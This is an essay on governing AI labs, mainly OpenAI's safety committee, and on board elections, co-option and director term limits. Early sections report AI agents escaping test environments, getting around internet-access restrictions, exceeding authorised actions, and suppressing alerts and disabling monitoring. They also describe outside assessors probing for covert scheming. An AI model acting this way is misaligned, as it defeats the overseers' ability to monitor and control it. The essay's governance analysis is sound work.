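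Some of the information may not have existed. OpenAI has automated monitors that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it has acknowledged that it did not run them on these evaluations. The anonymous hotline it set up in 2024 would not have helped much either, since employees use a hotline to report things they already think are wrong.

A fixed reporting rule would probably have done more. If OpenAI's staff had been required to tell the committee within two days whenever a model got out of its test environment, the directors would have heard in May, whatever the team that noticed thought of it. But directors might receive so many reports that they stopped reading them closely. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its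 agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested that claim, but a committee with one full-time assistant to sort reports could manage even 80 short ones.

It is also uncertain whether the committee could have stopped the tests. Its clearest power is to halt a release, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company used only internally, so a review before release would not have caught it. However, the committee's remit includes model development, and its approval right covers OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security, so it could probably have suspended the tests. The unpublished documents may settle this, and OpenAI should make the answer public, because its most capable models can now do serious damage before anyone outside the company uses them.

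OpenAI had good reasons to ask the committee to oversee the review afterwards, and it also brought in outsiders. According to OpenAI (2026), the security company CrowdStrike helped it check its understanding of what the models had done, and METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, worked on an independent assessment of the models' behaviour. But the committee had been responsible for overseeing the events under review, so its directors' own supervision was also in question, and none of this outside work, as OpenAI described it, covered that.

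### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI became more cautious after the attack. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares models for release, and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold. It restarted the large run on 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. That month OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

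The committee exists to supervise decisions like these, but there is little public evidence of what it did. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, mentions the paused training and the shelved model, and describes the committee as overseeing the company's determinations about risk. That description does not show whether the committee ordered the pause or only learned of it afterwards.

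It matters who decided to pause. If executives did, they deserve credit, but their choice is little evidence of what the committee would do if they wanted to continue. If the committee insisted, the 2025 agreements worked much as the attorneys general had hoped. Perhaps most likely, management proposed the pauses and the committee agreed, since executives had strong reasons of their own to avoid a second Hugging Face incident. This is a guess, which OpenAI could easily confirm or correct by publishing a short account of who decided what.

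The committee also had poor written standards for judging these decisions. As of September 2026, OpenAI had last updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy on when a model is safe to release, in April 2025, before the restructuring. The framework set out no safeguards for models at the highest level of risk, "critical", because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI then rated GPT-6 Astra critical for cyberattacks without having added them. The company had promised in August to revise the framework, but Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising safeguards in the meantime.

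The committee may halt a model even if it meets every threshold in the framework. But directors who must judge improvised safeguards need a lot of expert advice, some of it from people who didn't design the safeguards.

### Staff and lawyers of its own

Not For Private Gain argues that a committee of part-time directors needs full-time help. In September 2026, it found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to supervising OpenAI Group, though the Foundation had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. The campaigners also asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers.

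There is a reasonable case for the present arrangement. OpenAI Group employs the people who understand its models best, and any Foundation staff would have to ask them for information. Directors are also supposed to supervise managers rather than duplicate their work. If the Foundation had its own safety department, engineers could spend a lot of time explaining test results twice.

These are good objections to a large staff, but weak ones to three or four people hired only to read incident reports, talk to engineers and tell the directors what a briefing left out. The 2025 agreements allow OpenAI Group to lend the committee employees, but those employees would be checking the work of their colleagues and managers, and might have to go back to working for them afterwards. Sharing lawyers is even riskier, because if the committee and OpenAI Group disagreed about what the approval right covers,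 the company's lawyers would also represent the other side.

American securities law applies this reasoning to accounting. The audit committee of a listed company can hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. It appoints the outside auditor, who reports directly to it, so the executives responsible for the accounts don't control the person checking them. The law has no similar rule for a committee that supervises AI safety, so if OpenAI Group listed its shares, its audit committee would have a firmer legal right to independent advice than the safety committee that can halt its models.

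The Foundation could probably fix this without anyone's permission, since its board makes the final decision on how much support it needs. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on resources, but the company would have a good defence if the Foundation's directors had never asked for more. If the committee really has no staff, its members and the rest of the Foundation's board bear much of the responsibility.

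### What has improved since the attack

Christiano's arrival gave the committee a second member with deep technical knowledge of AI safety. He is also unlikely to accept reassurance easily. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Outsiders can currently verify very little about his committee, although he wrote that they should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify.

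In November 2026 OpenAI also announced agreements with four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, to assess its work. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they can examine unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers and consider whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect such behaviour. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error.

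METR's work on monitoring may be the most useful to the board, because directors can't learn about behaviour that nobody recorded. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's attorney general noted that in October OpenAI had reported another monitoring problem, in which agents the company was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying that every major AI lab has found similar behaviour, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

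The assessors will see far more than part-time directors can, and some will publish what they find. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. But OpenAI signed the agreements, and the main audience for Goodfire's work is the company's own researchers. The assessors would help the committee most if they could report to it directly and immediately, without first having to persuade a manager that a problem was serious. They cannot halt a release, so if a warning reached only management, the committee would be where it seems to have been in May 2026.

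## Elections and other ways to fill board seats

Better reporting to directors helps only if they are willing to act on what they learn, so it matters who picks them. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people with the public-interest role choose their own successors. The obvious alternative is to have other people elect those successors.

OpenAI's stated beneficiaries are all of humanity, and nobody can hold an election for eight billion people. Someone would have to choose a smaller electorate, and that choice would largely determine who wins. The sitting directors would probably make it, because they control the charity's rules. A board that wanted to avoid opposition could choose voters who support it and still say it had held an election.

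### How a charity gets voting members

Under Delaware law, a nonprofit corporation is supposed to have members, but its founding documents can define who they are. OpenAI's 2017 bylaws named the directors as the only members. California allows a charity to have no members, in which case the board makes the decisions that members would otherwise make.

Under California law, a person is legally a member of a charity if its articles or bylaws give them a vote on directors or on certain fundamental changes, such as a merger. Charities can also call people members without giving them a vote. Many museums, for example, have "members" who get free entry but have no say in who runs the museum.

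Besides voting at elections, legal members in both states can usually remove directors without giving a reason, inspect some of the charity's records for a proper purpose, and ask a court to settle a disputed election. These rights could matter as much as the vote, since members can find reasons in the records to vote against a director.

For OpenAI, Delaware's rules would mostly apply. To create voting members, the Foundation's directors would have to amend the bylaws, and also the certificate of incorporation if it conflicted with the change. They would need to define who qualifies and how voting works, and probably notify the attorneys general first. Outsiders ordinarily can't force the directors to create members, though a court order or a settlement with an attorney general might.

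The directors would also have to decide how hard the change should be to undo. If they put members' rights in bylaws that the board can amend alone, a later board that disliked the voters could abolish the election. A clause in the certificate requiring the members' consent to any such change would be much safer. A charity can also let an outsider, such as a university, appoint a director without creating members.

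### Who could vote or appoint

Employees know the most about what happens inside a lab. OpenAI staff noticed the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, and a director they had elected might have heard about them. But employees depend on the chief executive for their jobs and often own shares. The 2023 letter in which OpenAI employees demanded Altman's return suggests that they would have voted overwhelmingly for directors who supported him.

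A secret ballot might have produced a smaller majority, because employees signed that letter in front of their colleagues. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, made a similar point about a union drive at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. *Foundation rejects voluntary recognition of union* (Kolbe, Czarking0 and colleagues, 2026) reports his objection that some staff felt pressured because organisers could see who had signed, though he expected the union to win a secret vote anyway. Even with a secret ballot, employees should not choose most of a board that supervises their employer on the public's behalf, though letting them fill one seat would be easier to defend.

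Letting donors elect the board makes sense for a charity that relies on donations, but the OpenAI Foundation does not. Many of the donors on its roll would be people who gave years ago, including Elon Musk. Opening membership to anyone who pays a fee would make votes cheap to buy. The Organization for Transformative Works, which runs a large fan fiction archive, lets its paying members elect its board. OTW (2025) reported that 2,197 of 15,138 eligible voters took part that year, or 14.5%, down from 22.8% the year before. If a charity charged $10 for membership, someone could buy that many votes for about $22,000.

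If ChatGPT's users elected board members, the electorate would number in the hundreds of millions but might still not represent the public. Users may prefer cheaper models with fewer restrictions, while some of the people at greatest risk from AI have never used it. Users know whether the product is useful but almost nothing about how OpenAI tests it. OpenAI would also hold the list of voters and control the easiest way to reach them, and outsiders could create fake accounts.

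Partner organisations are easier to verify than individual voters, and they have staff who can study the candidates. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, lets its local chapters and its member organisations each elect trustees. In the 2025 elections, 113 of 121 chapters and 47 of 76 member organisations voted (Internet Society, 2025), a far higher turnout than in most elections among individuals. An AI lab could ask universities, consumer groups and safety institutes to vote, but somebody would have to choose them, and any that received the Foundation's grants would have a reason not to annoy its directors. Business partners such as Microsoft would be worse voters, because they profit from the company the directors supervise.

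Public officials could appoint board members. They have a democratic mandate, and some can see classified intelligence about what AI systems can do, but they also face pressure to please their parties. The president appoints most trustees of the Kennedy Center, the national arts centre in Washington. In February 2025 Donald Trump dismissed several trustees his predecessor had chosen, and the board then elected him chairman. A president with the same power over OpenAI could use it to help allies or punish critics. Splitting appointments among officials from different parties and states would reduce this danger, but most of humanity would still be unrepresented because all the officials would be American.

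The last option is to draw citizens by lot, usually with quotas so that the group resembles the population. Lobbyists can't cultivate the members in advance because nobody knows who will be chosen. Most members would know little about AI at first, and would depend on whoever wrote their briefing papers and picked the experts they heard from. If OpenAI did both, it would have a lot of influence over the result. Citizens drawn by lot seem better suited to choosing among qualified candidates over a few weeks than to supervising a lab for years.

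### What happened at Wikimedia

The Wikimedia Foundation has let its volunteers vote on board seats for about two decades. The board fills five of its 12 seats itself, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales holds one, and volunteers and affiliated organisations select people for the other six (Kolbe, Soni and HaeB, 2025, *The election that isn't*, in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper).

*Democracy in action* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2024) reports that anyone with more than about 300 edits was likely to qualify to vote in the 2024 election. This is a clever test because making 300 edits takes time and teaches people something about the project. AI labs have no obvious equivalent. If too many people stand, the affiliates cut the list. Voters then rank the remaining candidates, and when a candidate is eliminated, that candidate's ballots go to each voter's next choice, which makes it hard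 for a single large bloc to take every seat.

Few eligible voters take part in Wikimedia Foundation board elections. Turnout in 2021 was 10.13%, against a goal of 20%, according to Wikimedia's own review, *Wikimedia Foundation elections/2021/Post Analysis*. In 2022, 5,957 people voted, fewer than in 2021. An analysis, *thoughts on the reduced turnout in the 2022 wmf board elections* (2022), attributes the drop mainly to a smaller field of candidates with less support in the biggest communities, and partly to the end of special outreach in Japanese, Catalan and Czech. About 6,000 people voted in 2024, according to Meta-Wiki's *Preliminary results of the 2024 Wikimedia Foundation Board of Trustees elections* (2024).

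Those who do vote are not typical of the people Wikipedia serves. An opinion piece in The Signpost (2024) pointed out that 42% of voters in 2022 came from the English and German Wikipedias, and blamed this for the failure of candidates from Africa, Asia and Latin America. Bobby Shabangu, a South African, won a seat in 2025, so candidates from these regions can win despite this bias. An election meant to represent humanity would face the same problem on a larger scale.

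Voters also re-elected trustees after the board overruled a vote. In July 2024 the board refused to ratify the Movement Charter, a proposed constitution for Wikimedia's volunteers and organisations. *Movement Charter/Ratification/Voting* (2024) records that the charter had won 73.30% of individual votes and 83.78% of affiliates' votes, excluding neutral ones. A trustee objected that the quorum was only 2% of eligible voters, according to The Signpost (2024). *One election's end, another election's beginning* (Bri, HaeB and colleagues, 2024) reports that two trustees closely associated with the veto won re-election that autumn. Perhaps most voters cared less about the charter than its supporters thought, or judged the trustees on their whole record.

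Legally, though, all these votes are only recommendations. Winners still have to pass checks, and the board then decides whether to appoint them. The bylaws required community voting until December 2020, when the board replaced that requirement with a vaguer "nomination process". Wales had said he would support only a version that explicitly kept the vote, but the board approved the change unanimously.

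The board used its discretion in 2025, after affiliates had chosen six finalists for two seats. Voting was due to start on 27 August, but on 21 August the foundation postponed it until October so that interviews and background checks could come first. The board adopted a new policy for reviewing candidates on 1 October and removed two of the six finalists on 3 October.

One of them, Ravan Al-Taie, had faced press criticism for social media posts about the war in Gaza, and she said the coverage had distorted and mistranslated her words. The other, Lane Rasberry, said the board had told him he lacked experience with collective decision-making in the community, which puzzled people who knew his long record as an editor. The trustee Victoria Doronina later gave her personal reasons for opposing both. According to The Wikipedian's *October Surprise* (2025), she objected that Rasberry had encouraged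 users to send him requests for information, which she thought would conflict with a trustee's duty of confidentiality.

The Wikimedia Foundation (2025) defended the board by saying that checking candidates before the vote avoided a situation where it was "unable to implement the outcome following the community vote". This is a good argument for early checks, since rejecting a winner would have caused even more anger, but it doesn't excuse adopting the policy after the shortlist was public or giving voters so little explanation. More than 200 people and 20 organisations signed petitions supporting one or both candidates, and many signatories promised to boycott the vote.

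The vote went ahead with four candidates. *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue* (Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe, 2025) reports that Shabangu won in the second round of counting and Michał Buczyński in the fifth. The German affiliate suggested that the foundation stop calling the process an election. An AI lab that kept the same power to refuse candidates should follow that advice, to be honest about how it fills its board seats.

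### Published proposals for AI labs

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) suggests several ways to give the public more control of AI companies. In one, a perpetual purpose trust, which exists to serve a purpose rather than named people, would hold a "golden share" that can outvote all other shares. A committee would run the trust, with members either drawn by lot as a representative sample of the public or elected by stakeholders.

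Anthropic's Trust already has part of this design, and Anthropic could move toward the proposal by changing how trustees get their seats. The golden share would still be far more powerful than the Trust's Class T share. Investors would be alarmed, with some reason, by a committee of randomly chosen citizens that could outvote them all on every question.

Their other proposal is an oversight board of citizens drawn by lot or, as "perhaps a more palatable option", a board that such citizens choose from a list. State governors or other officials could nominate the candidates. The second version seems better because it asks ordinary people to compare candidates and leaves the technical work to those they choose.

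Seger and colleagues add that two or three board members might commit to voting however a public poll or citizens' assembly decides. This would be awkward for directors, who owe the organisation their own judgement and often see confidential evidence that a poll could not take into account. It might suit broad questions of values, such as which uses of AI a company should refuse to support. Meta has already run large public deliberations on such questions, and OpenAI funded experiments in 2023 on democratic ways to set rules for AI. But companies concede much less by taking advice on rules than by letting the public choose directors.

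In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) consider a different kind of body, which advises a company or makes binding decisions under a contract with it. They suggest that a special formation committee will often be the best way to choose the first members, because a board that starts badly may not survive. Google announced an AI ethics council in 2019 and closed it about a week later, partly because employees objected to two of its members.

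Schuett and colleagues think a board is more independent if it makes later appointments itself, since the company could otherwise change the board's direction over time. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, works roughly this way. Anyone can suggest a candidate, and a committee of the board reviews qualifications and runs a background check.

This is a serious argument for self-perpetuating boards, but it assumes that the company would otherwise make the appointments. It is much weaker for the OpenAI Foundation, because most of its directors also sit on the company's board, so letting them choose their successors does little to keep the company out of the choice.

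Schuett and colleagues also say that nobody should be able to remove a member over a substantive decision. They would require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct. In an election, by contrast, voters are supposed to remove people for bad decisions. The risk of losing an election makes a director less free to support an unpopular but necessary delay, but it also makes it harder for a director who keeps making bad decisions to stay for ten years.

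### Should an AI lab hold elections?

An election would give directors a claim to authority that they currently lack. OpenAI's directors say they act for humanity, but nobody outside the board chose them to do so. When four directors dismissed Altman in 2023, they couldn't point to voters who had asked them to supervise him. Elections also let voters remove directors who are lazy or too close to the chief executive, without proving that they broke the law.

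The danger is that a small, organised group would win. Buczyński began the Wikimedia count with 1,298 votes and gained his seat after other candidates' ballots transferred to him. OpenAI has several thousand employees, and its investors have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. If a few thousand votes could decide who can halt a model's release, many people would pay for them. A larger electorate would be harder to buy but would know less about the candidates, so advertising would matter more.

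Campaigning also fits badly with the job. Directors of an AI lab handle secrets about security and unreleased models, so those who did well might be unable to tell voters what they had done. A candidate might promise to publish everything or never to delay a product, then learn something in office that made the promise reckless. Many good candidates, especially researchers, would rather not campaign.

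Electing only a few board members would reduce these risks, because a captured minority could do limited damage. Another compromise is to let voters approve or reject a single list of candidates. ORCID, a nonprofit that gives researchers unique identification numbers, held such a vote in 2025. According to ORCID's *Results*, 423 of 1,404 electors took part and 95% approved the list. Voters cannot choose between candidates, and most lists will pass easily, but a large "no" vote would be hard for a board to ignore.

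Boards can also suspend their own elections. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, had a dispute in 2025 over candidates who became ineligible because they didn't sign its board agreement. In a forum thread, *Poll*, a voter asked whether OSI had thrown votes away and was told that it could not tally votes for ineligible candidates. OSI (2026) then cancelled that spring's election and set up a working group to review how it selects directors. There may be good reasons for the pause, but it is uncomfortable that sitting directors suspended the process that could replace them.

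Electing an AI lab's whole board seems likely to work badly. Few people are well qualified to supervise dangerous technology, the incentives to capture the vote are very strong, and no electorate is both well informed and free of ties to the company.

### Nominations from outside

A formal nomination procedure would keep some of the benefits with less of the risk. The board would publish what it was looking for, outsiders would propose candidates, and the directors would choose from that list. In a similar arrangement, the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of technical experts, selects some of the Internet Society's trustees under a published procedure.

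The criteria should be set carefully, because narrow ones can protect insiders. In July 2026 Wikimedia's board proposed requiring candidates to have spent at least two of the past six years in one of a set of roles. These included serving on the board of an organisation at least a tenth of the foundation's size, or holding certain senior volunteer posts. Kolbe and colleagues note that volunteers without such posts could no longer stand.

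Editors quickly saw how to get around this. One promised to support almost any active administrator in good standing who applied to become a "bureaucrat", one of the qualifying posts. Another pointed out that the post is much easier to get on some Wikimedia projects than on others. The board was still taking comments and expected to refine the rules. But criteria based on job titles encourage people to seek titles in order to qualify. It would be better to ask for evidence of relevant knowledge, independence from the company and willingness to challenge executives, and to explain how each person chosen meets these criteria.

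The OpenAI Foundation could try this without holding an election or making major changes to its governing documents. When it next needs a Foundation-only director, it could ask three or four outside bodies, perhaps a scientific academy, a consumer group and a university consortium, to nominate two people each. It could commit to choosing one of the nominees or explaining publicly why it rejected them all. Anthropic's trustees could do the same when they fill a seat on the Trust.

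Wikimedia's experience suggests finishing background checks before publishing any candidates' names, and giving someone other than the directors a say in who is eligible. James Heilman, a former Wikimedia trustee, proposed that elected volunteers oversee decisions about eligibility under confidentiality agreements. An AI lab could use a retired judge or a small outside panel to review the sensitive material and say whether the board's reasons for excluding a candidate were fair.

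The directors would still choose the nominating bodies, and could choose ones unlikely to challenge them. Naming the bodies years in advance and requiring an attorney general's consent to replace them would make this harder. The directors could also reject every good candidate on the list, but they would have to do so publicly, which no one can currently require of them.

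## Turnover, tenure and term limits

Outside nominations matter only when a seat opens. The OpenAI Foundation's directors and Anthropic's trustees come up for renewal every year, but their colleagues can renew them repeatedly. A board that wanted regular openings would need a rule requiring members to leave, such as a term limit.

### Terms, limits and retirement ages

A term is how long a director serves before someone must decide whether to keep them. A term limit caps how many consecutive terms a director can serve. A director with one-year terms and no limit could stay for 30 years, while a director limited to a single nine-year term must leave after nine. Staggered terms end in different years, which prevents the whole board from leaving at once but doesn't require any particular director to leave.

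A retirement age requires directors to leave at a set age, however long they have served. It is a crude substitute for a term limit because people join boards at very different ages. *Zombie Board* (Huang and Hilary, 2018) found a correlation of only 0.45 between directors' ages and their years of service at American companies. A retirement age of 70 would have kept Ben Bernanke, who was 72, off Anthropic's Trust, but would let someone who joined at 40 stay for 30 years.

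### How fast a board can change

If a board has n seats and staggered terms of T years, about n/T seats open each year, so the m seats needed for a majority take roughly m × T/n years to open.

The Foundation's board has 11 seats, so a majority is six. With three-year terms, an average of 3.7 seats would open each year (four, four and then three), and a majority could change within two years. With nine-year terms, only 1.2 seats would open each year, and replacing a majority would take about five years (6 × 9/11).

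| Rule for an 11-seat board | Seats open each year | Time to replace a majority | Average service if everyone stays as long as allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year terms, no limit | 11 | Up to 1 year | No ceiling |
| Staggered three-year terms, no limit | 3.7 | Under 2 years | No ceiling |
| Staggered three-year terms, maximum of two | 3.7 | Under 2 years | 3 years |
| Staggered single nine-year terms | 1.2 | About 5 years | 4.5 years |

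The averages in the last column assume that directors joined at even intervals. At any moment some have just arrived and others are about to leave, so the average is half the maximum.

The formula counts opportunities to replace directors, but if directors can serve again, every seat could open on schedule without anybody leaving. Boards can also change much faster than the formula implies, as OpenAI's did in 2023, when three of its nine directors resigned in about seven months.

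Staggered terms matter less on a self-perpetuating board than on one that shareholders elect. Outsiders don't vote for the OpenAI Foundation's directors, so they can't take over the board through elections, and staggered terms would mainly preserve experience. They might also protect a minority of directors from colleagues who wanted to drop all their opponents at one annual election, but only if those colleagues couldn't remove them mid-term.

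### Needing your colleagues' votes

A director who wants another term needs the support of other directors they may have to oppose. Those directors can let a dissenter's term expire without ever making a threat, and the public may never learn that there was a disagreement. With annual renewal, a director who tries to delay a model could lose their seat within a year.

Wealthy or prominent directors may not mind losing a seat, but those who care most about AI safety might, because they think the work is important. They could easily persuade themselves to stay quiet this time and save their influence for a more serious problem.

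*A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* models a board whose directors each have a private and uncertain impression of the chief executive's ability. They discuss it and vote on dismissal, and a chief executive who survives may punish those who voted against him or her. A director with doubts therefore has a reason to keep them private unless enough colleagues seem likely to agree. Ilya Sutskever behaved similarly at OpenAI, where he waited at least a year for a board on which he thought he could win a vote to dismiss the chief executive.

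Directors who succeed in removing a chief executive may also harm their own careers. Board Agenda's *Sacking a CEO can harm a board director's career* (2025) describes a Swiss study of the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American companies. After a board forced out a chief executive, the votes that shareholders withheld from the directors involved rose by nearly 20% on average, and the effect lasted three years. These directors were also more likely to stop serving on boards altogether. Those who continued typically lost seats within five years, mostly at the company where the dismissal happened.

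The penalty seemed to apply when the dismissal suggested that the board had supervised the chief executive badly, so shareholders may have been punishing directors for acting too late rather than for acting at all. But a director deciding how to vote can't be sure that others will make that distinction, and three of the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman lost their seats within days.

### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

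Even directors who never worry about renewal may feel loyal to the person who helped bring them in. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, tested this by looking at when directors joined. They call a director co-opted if the chief executive was already in office, and measure a board's co-option like this:

Co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive took office ÷ all directors

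In a sample of S&P 1500 companies from 1996 to 2010, an average of 47% of a board's directors were co-opted, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points.

On boards with average co-option, chief executives were noticeably more likely to lose their jobs when the company's shares did worse. When co-option was one standard deviation higher, the link between poor returns and dismissal was almost two-thirds weaker, falling from 1.33 to 0.48 on the study's scale. On a fully co-opted board, it was only 0.09. A one-standard-deviation increase in co-option was also associated with 7% higher pay for the chief executive, or about $345,000 more a year.

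The share of independent directors, which most governance rules rely on, explained much less. Independent directors who joined after the chief executive did not seem to supervise any better than co-opted directors with ties to the company. Those already on the board before the chief executive arrived were the ones associated with a stronger link between performance and the chief executive's dismissal.

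Poorly supervised companies might also differ from others in ways unrelated to co-option. To address this, Coles and colleagues used a 2002 rule change that required companies listed on American stock exchanges to have a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short added new directors, who counted as co-opted because they joined after the chief executive took office. The researchers found a similar pattern, though the evidence on dismissal was statistically weaker. The link also remained when they accounted for the chief executive's years in office and for directors' inexperience.

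The study's definition of dismissal is less convincing. Companies often disguise dismissals as resignations, so the study counted any chief executive who left before 60 as forced out. That rule would correctly include Altman, who was 38 in November 2023, but it would also include a 50-year-old who left for a better job. In the same estimates, early departures were more common under heavily co-opted boards when returns were ordinary, and some of those departures were probably voluntary. The study is therefore weaker evidence that co-opted boards rarely change chief executives than that they respond less to bad performance.

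Later work broadly supports the finding on dismissal, but not always the view that the effect is bad. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* also found that chief executives' pay and job security depended less on performance when more of the independent directors were co-opted. But it linked co-opted boards to more innovation, and suggested that managers take more worthwhile risks when they are less likely to lose their jobs over one failure. At an AI lab, a secure chief executive might be more willing to delay a profitable model for safety, or to gamble on a dangerous one.

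*Co-Opted Directors and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) is closer to a charity's concerns because it looks at how companies treat society, rather than how profitable they are. It found that American companies with more co-option performed worse on social responsibility. This is a correlation, and social responsibility ratings are a rough guide to how a company behaves, but the finding is some evidence that co-option may harm people other than shareholders.

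### OpenAI's co-option score

Nine of the ten Foundation directors other than Altman joined at or after his return in November 2023. The exception, Adam D'Angelo, joined in 2018, a year before Altman became chief executive. The measure divides by the whole board, including Altman, so OpenAI's score is 9/11, or 0.82, about one standard deviation above the average company in Coles and colleagues' data. Counting Altman's return to the board in 2024 as a new appointment would raise the score to 0.91.

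The score was 0.17 on the eve of his dismissal, when only one of six directors (Helen Toner) had joined after he became chief executive. By March 2024 it had risen to 0.71.

OpenAI's case fits the research, since a board with few co-opted directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and a heavily co-opted board replaced it. But Toner, the only co-opted director in 2023, voted to dismiss him, so the timing of her successors' appointments does not by itself show that they are less willing to oppose him.

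The measure also can't show who chose a director. Bret Taylor joined through a settlement between Altman and the directors who had dismissed him, so he had to be acceptable to both sides. Paul Christiano publicly criticised the company's handling of risk as he joined. At Anthropic, every outside director counts as co-opted because Dario Amodei has led the company since its founding, but the Trust elected three of the four outside directors in office in October 2026.

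Findings about listed companies may not apply to the Foundation. The studies mostly measure boards by share returns, profits and pay. A charity might need to dismiss a chief executive whose financial results are excellent, and none of the studies tests whether co-opted directors would do that. Shareholders at listed companies also vote on directors, though they nearly always approve the company's candidates. The Foundation's directors don't need that approval, which could make loyalty to insiders a bigger problem.

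The score is a good reason to ask for evidence of the nine directors' independence, but it does not show whether they are independent. Zico Kolter's testimony about the delays his committee requested is more informative than the date he joined.

### How long is too long?

Co-option depends on whether directors joined before or after the chief executive, while tenure is how long they have served. Directors learn about a company over time, but may also grow too comfortable with its managers. Huang and Hilary tried to find out when the harm from that comfort begins to outweigh the benefit of learning.

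A study of 2,222 American companies between 1998 and 2010 found that companies' market value relative to their assets rose with the average tenure of their outside directors, peaked at around eight to 11 years, and then fell. The quality of acquisitions and financial reporting followed a similar curve.

The differences were small. An increase in average tenure from five years to seven was associated with a rise in value from 1.697 to 1.720 times assets, or 2.7% of a standard deviation. Boards with an average tenure above 11 years did worse than those in the best range by 9.7% of a standard deviation, and those below eight years did worse by 4.3%.

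Badly run companies might struggle to attract new directors, which would make long tenure a symptom of poor performance rather than a cause. Huang and Hilary therefore looked at how share prices changed when outside directors died suddenly. Prices rose by an average of 1% over three days when a death moved the board's average tenure closer to ten years, and fell by 1.4% when it moved the average further away. This method can't fully separate the effect of average tenure from the effect of losing a particular director. If a board's average is already below ten years, the death of a long-serving director lowers it further, but the share price may fall simply because investors valued that director.

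The ten-year peak doesn't support making directors leave after ten years, because the study measured average tenure. If directors joined at even intervals and all left after ten years, the average would be only five years. A board would need a limit of about 16 years to keep its average at eight.

OpenAI's outside directors had served for an average of about 2.4 years in November 2026, even including D'Angelo's eight and a half. If nobody joined or left, the average would not reach eight until 2032. The study also found that short tenure did more harm at companies that outsiders had trouble understanding, and that long tenure did more harm at companies with a powerful chief executive, such as a founder. OpenAI seems to meet both conditions, though the researchers judged how hard a company was to understand from analysts' coverage and forecasts, not from its technology. For now, its directors'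 short tenure looks like the more pressing problem.

### What charities do, and what the law requires

Listed companies rarely have term limits, but charities often do. *Term Limits* (2019), by BoardSource, which advises nonprofit boards, reports that 72% of American nonprofit boards had limits in its 2017 survey. More than 1,300 organisations took part, according to the American Alliance of Museums' *Museum Board Leadership 2017* (2018). The most common rule was two consecutive three-year terms.

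More recent figures are lower. BoardSource's *Terms and Term Limits* says that 95% of boards have fixed terms but only 54% limit how many terms a person can serve. CAPTRUST's *Nonprofit Board Member Term Limits* reports that 66% had limits in 2025. CAPTRUST is an investment adviser and surveyed a different group of nonprofits, so these numbers don't establish a trend. They suggest that the Foundation would be in a large minority if it still has no limit.

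BoardSource recommends term limits, but their popularity doesn't show that they work. *Leading with Intent*, its report on an earlier survey, warns that the data describe what boards do rather than what they should do. In addition, few charities supervise anything like OpenAI.

Under the California Corporations Code's *§ 5220*, charity directors normally serve terms of up to four years, or up to six if the charity has no members. An earlier version, *Section 5220* (2011), set terms at one year if a charity's rules did not specify a length, and allowed charities to stagger terms. Neither version limits how many terms a director may serve.

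California's maximum term for directors probably doesn't bind OpenAI. American courts generally apply the law of the state where a corporation was formed to its directors' terms, and the Foundation is a Delaware corporation. California's attorney general supervises the charity's assets and conduct in the state, but that doesn't mean every California rule about boards applies to it. Whether the maximum applies makes little practical difference, because OpenAI's 2017 bylaws already called for annual elections, well within the limit.

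Delaware law does not limit how many years the Foundation's directors can serve. The Foundation could adopt a limit itself, or an attorney general could ask for one in a future settlement.

### The case for a limit, and the case against

Term limits are most useful where nobody outside the board can vote a director out. Other directors may know that a colleague has stopped reading the board papers or has become too close to the chief executive, but find it awkward to say so. With a limit, that director eventually leaves without anyone having to argue for it. BoardSource (2016) calls this a respectful way to remove unproductive members, and adds that regular turnover makes a board think about what kinds of people it needs.

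New directors may also question things that everyone else has got used to. Directors who hear for years about models escaping their test environments could come to see it as routine, as some OpenAI staff seem to have done. A newcomer is more likely to ask why anyone finds it acceptable.

Term limits tell a board when directors will leave, so it can start looking for replacements a year ahead. But a six-year limit would not have prevented the vacancies of 2023, because none of the three directors who left had served that long. A deadline for filling empty seats would have helped more, especially if an outside body could make the appointment when the board missed the deadline.

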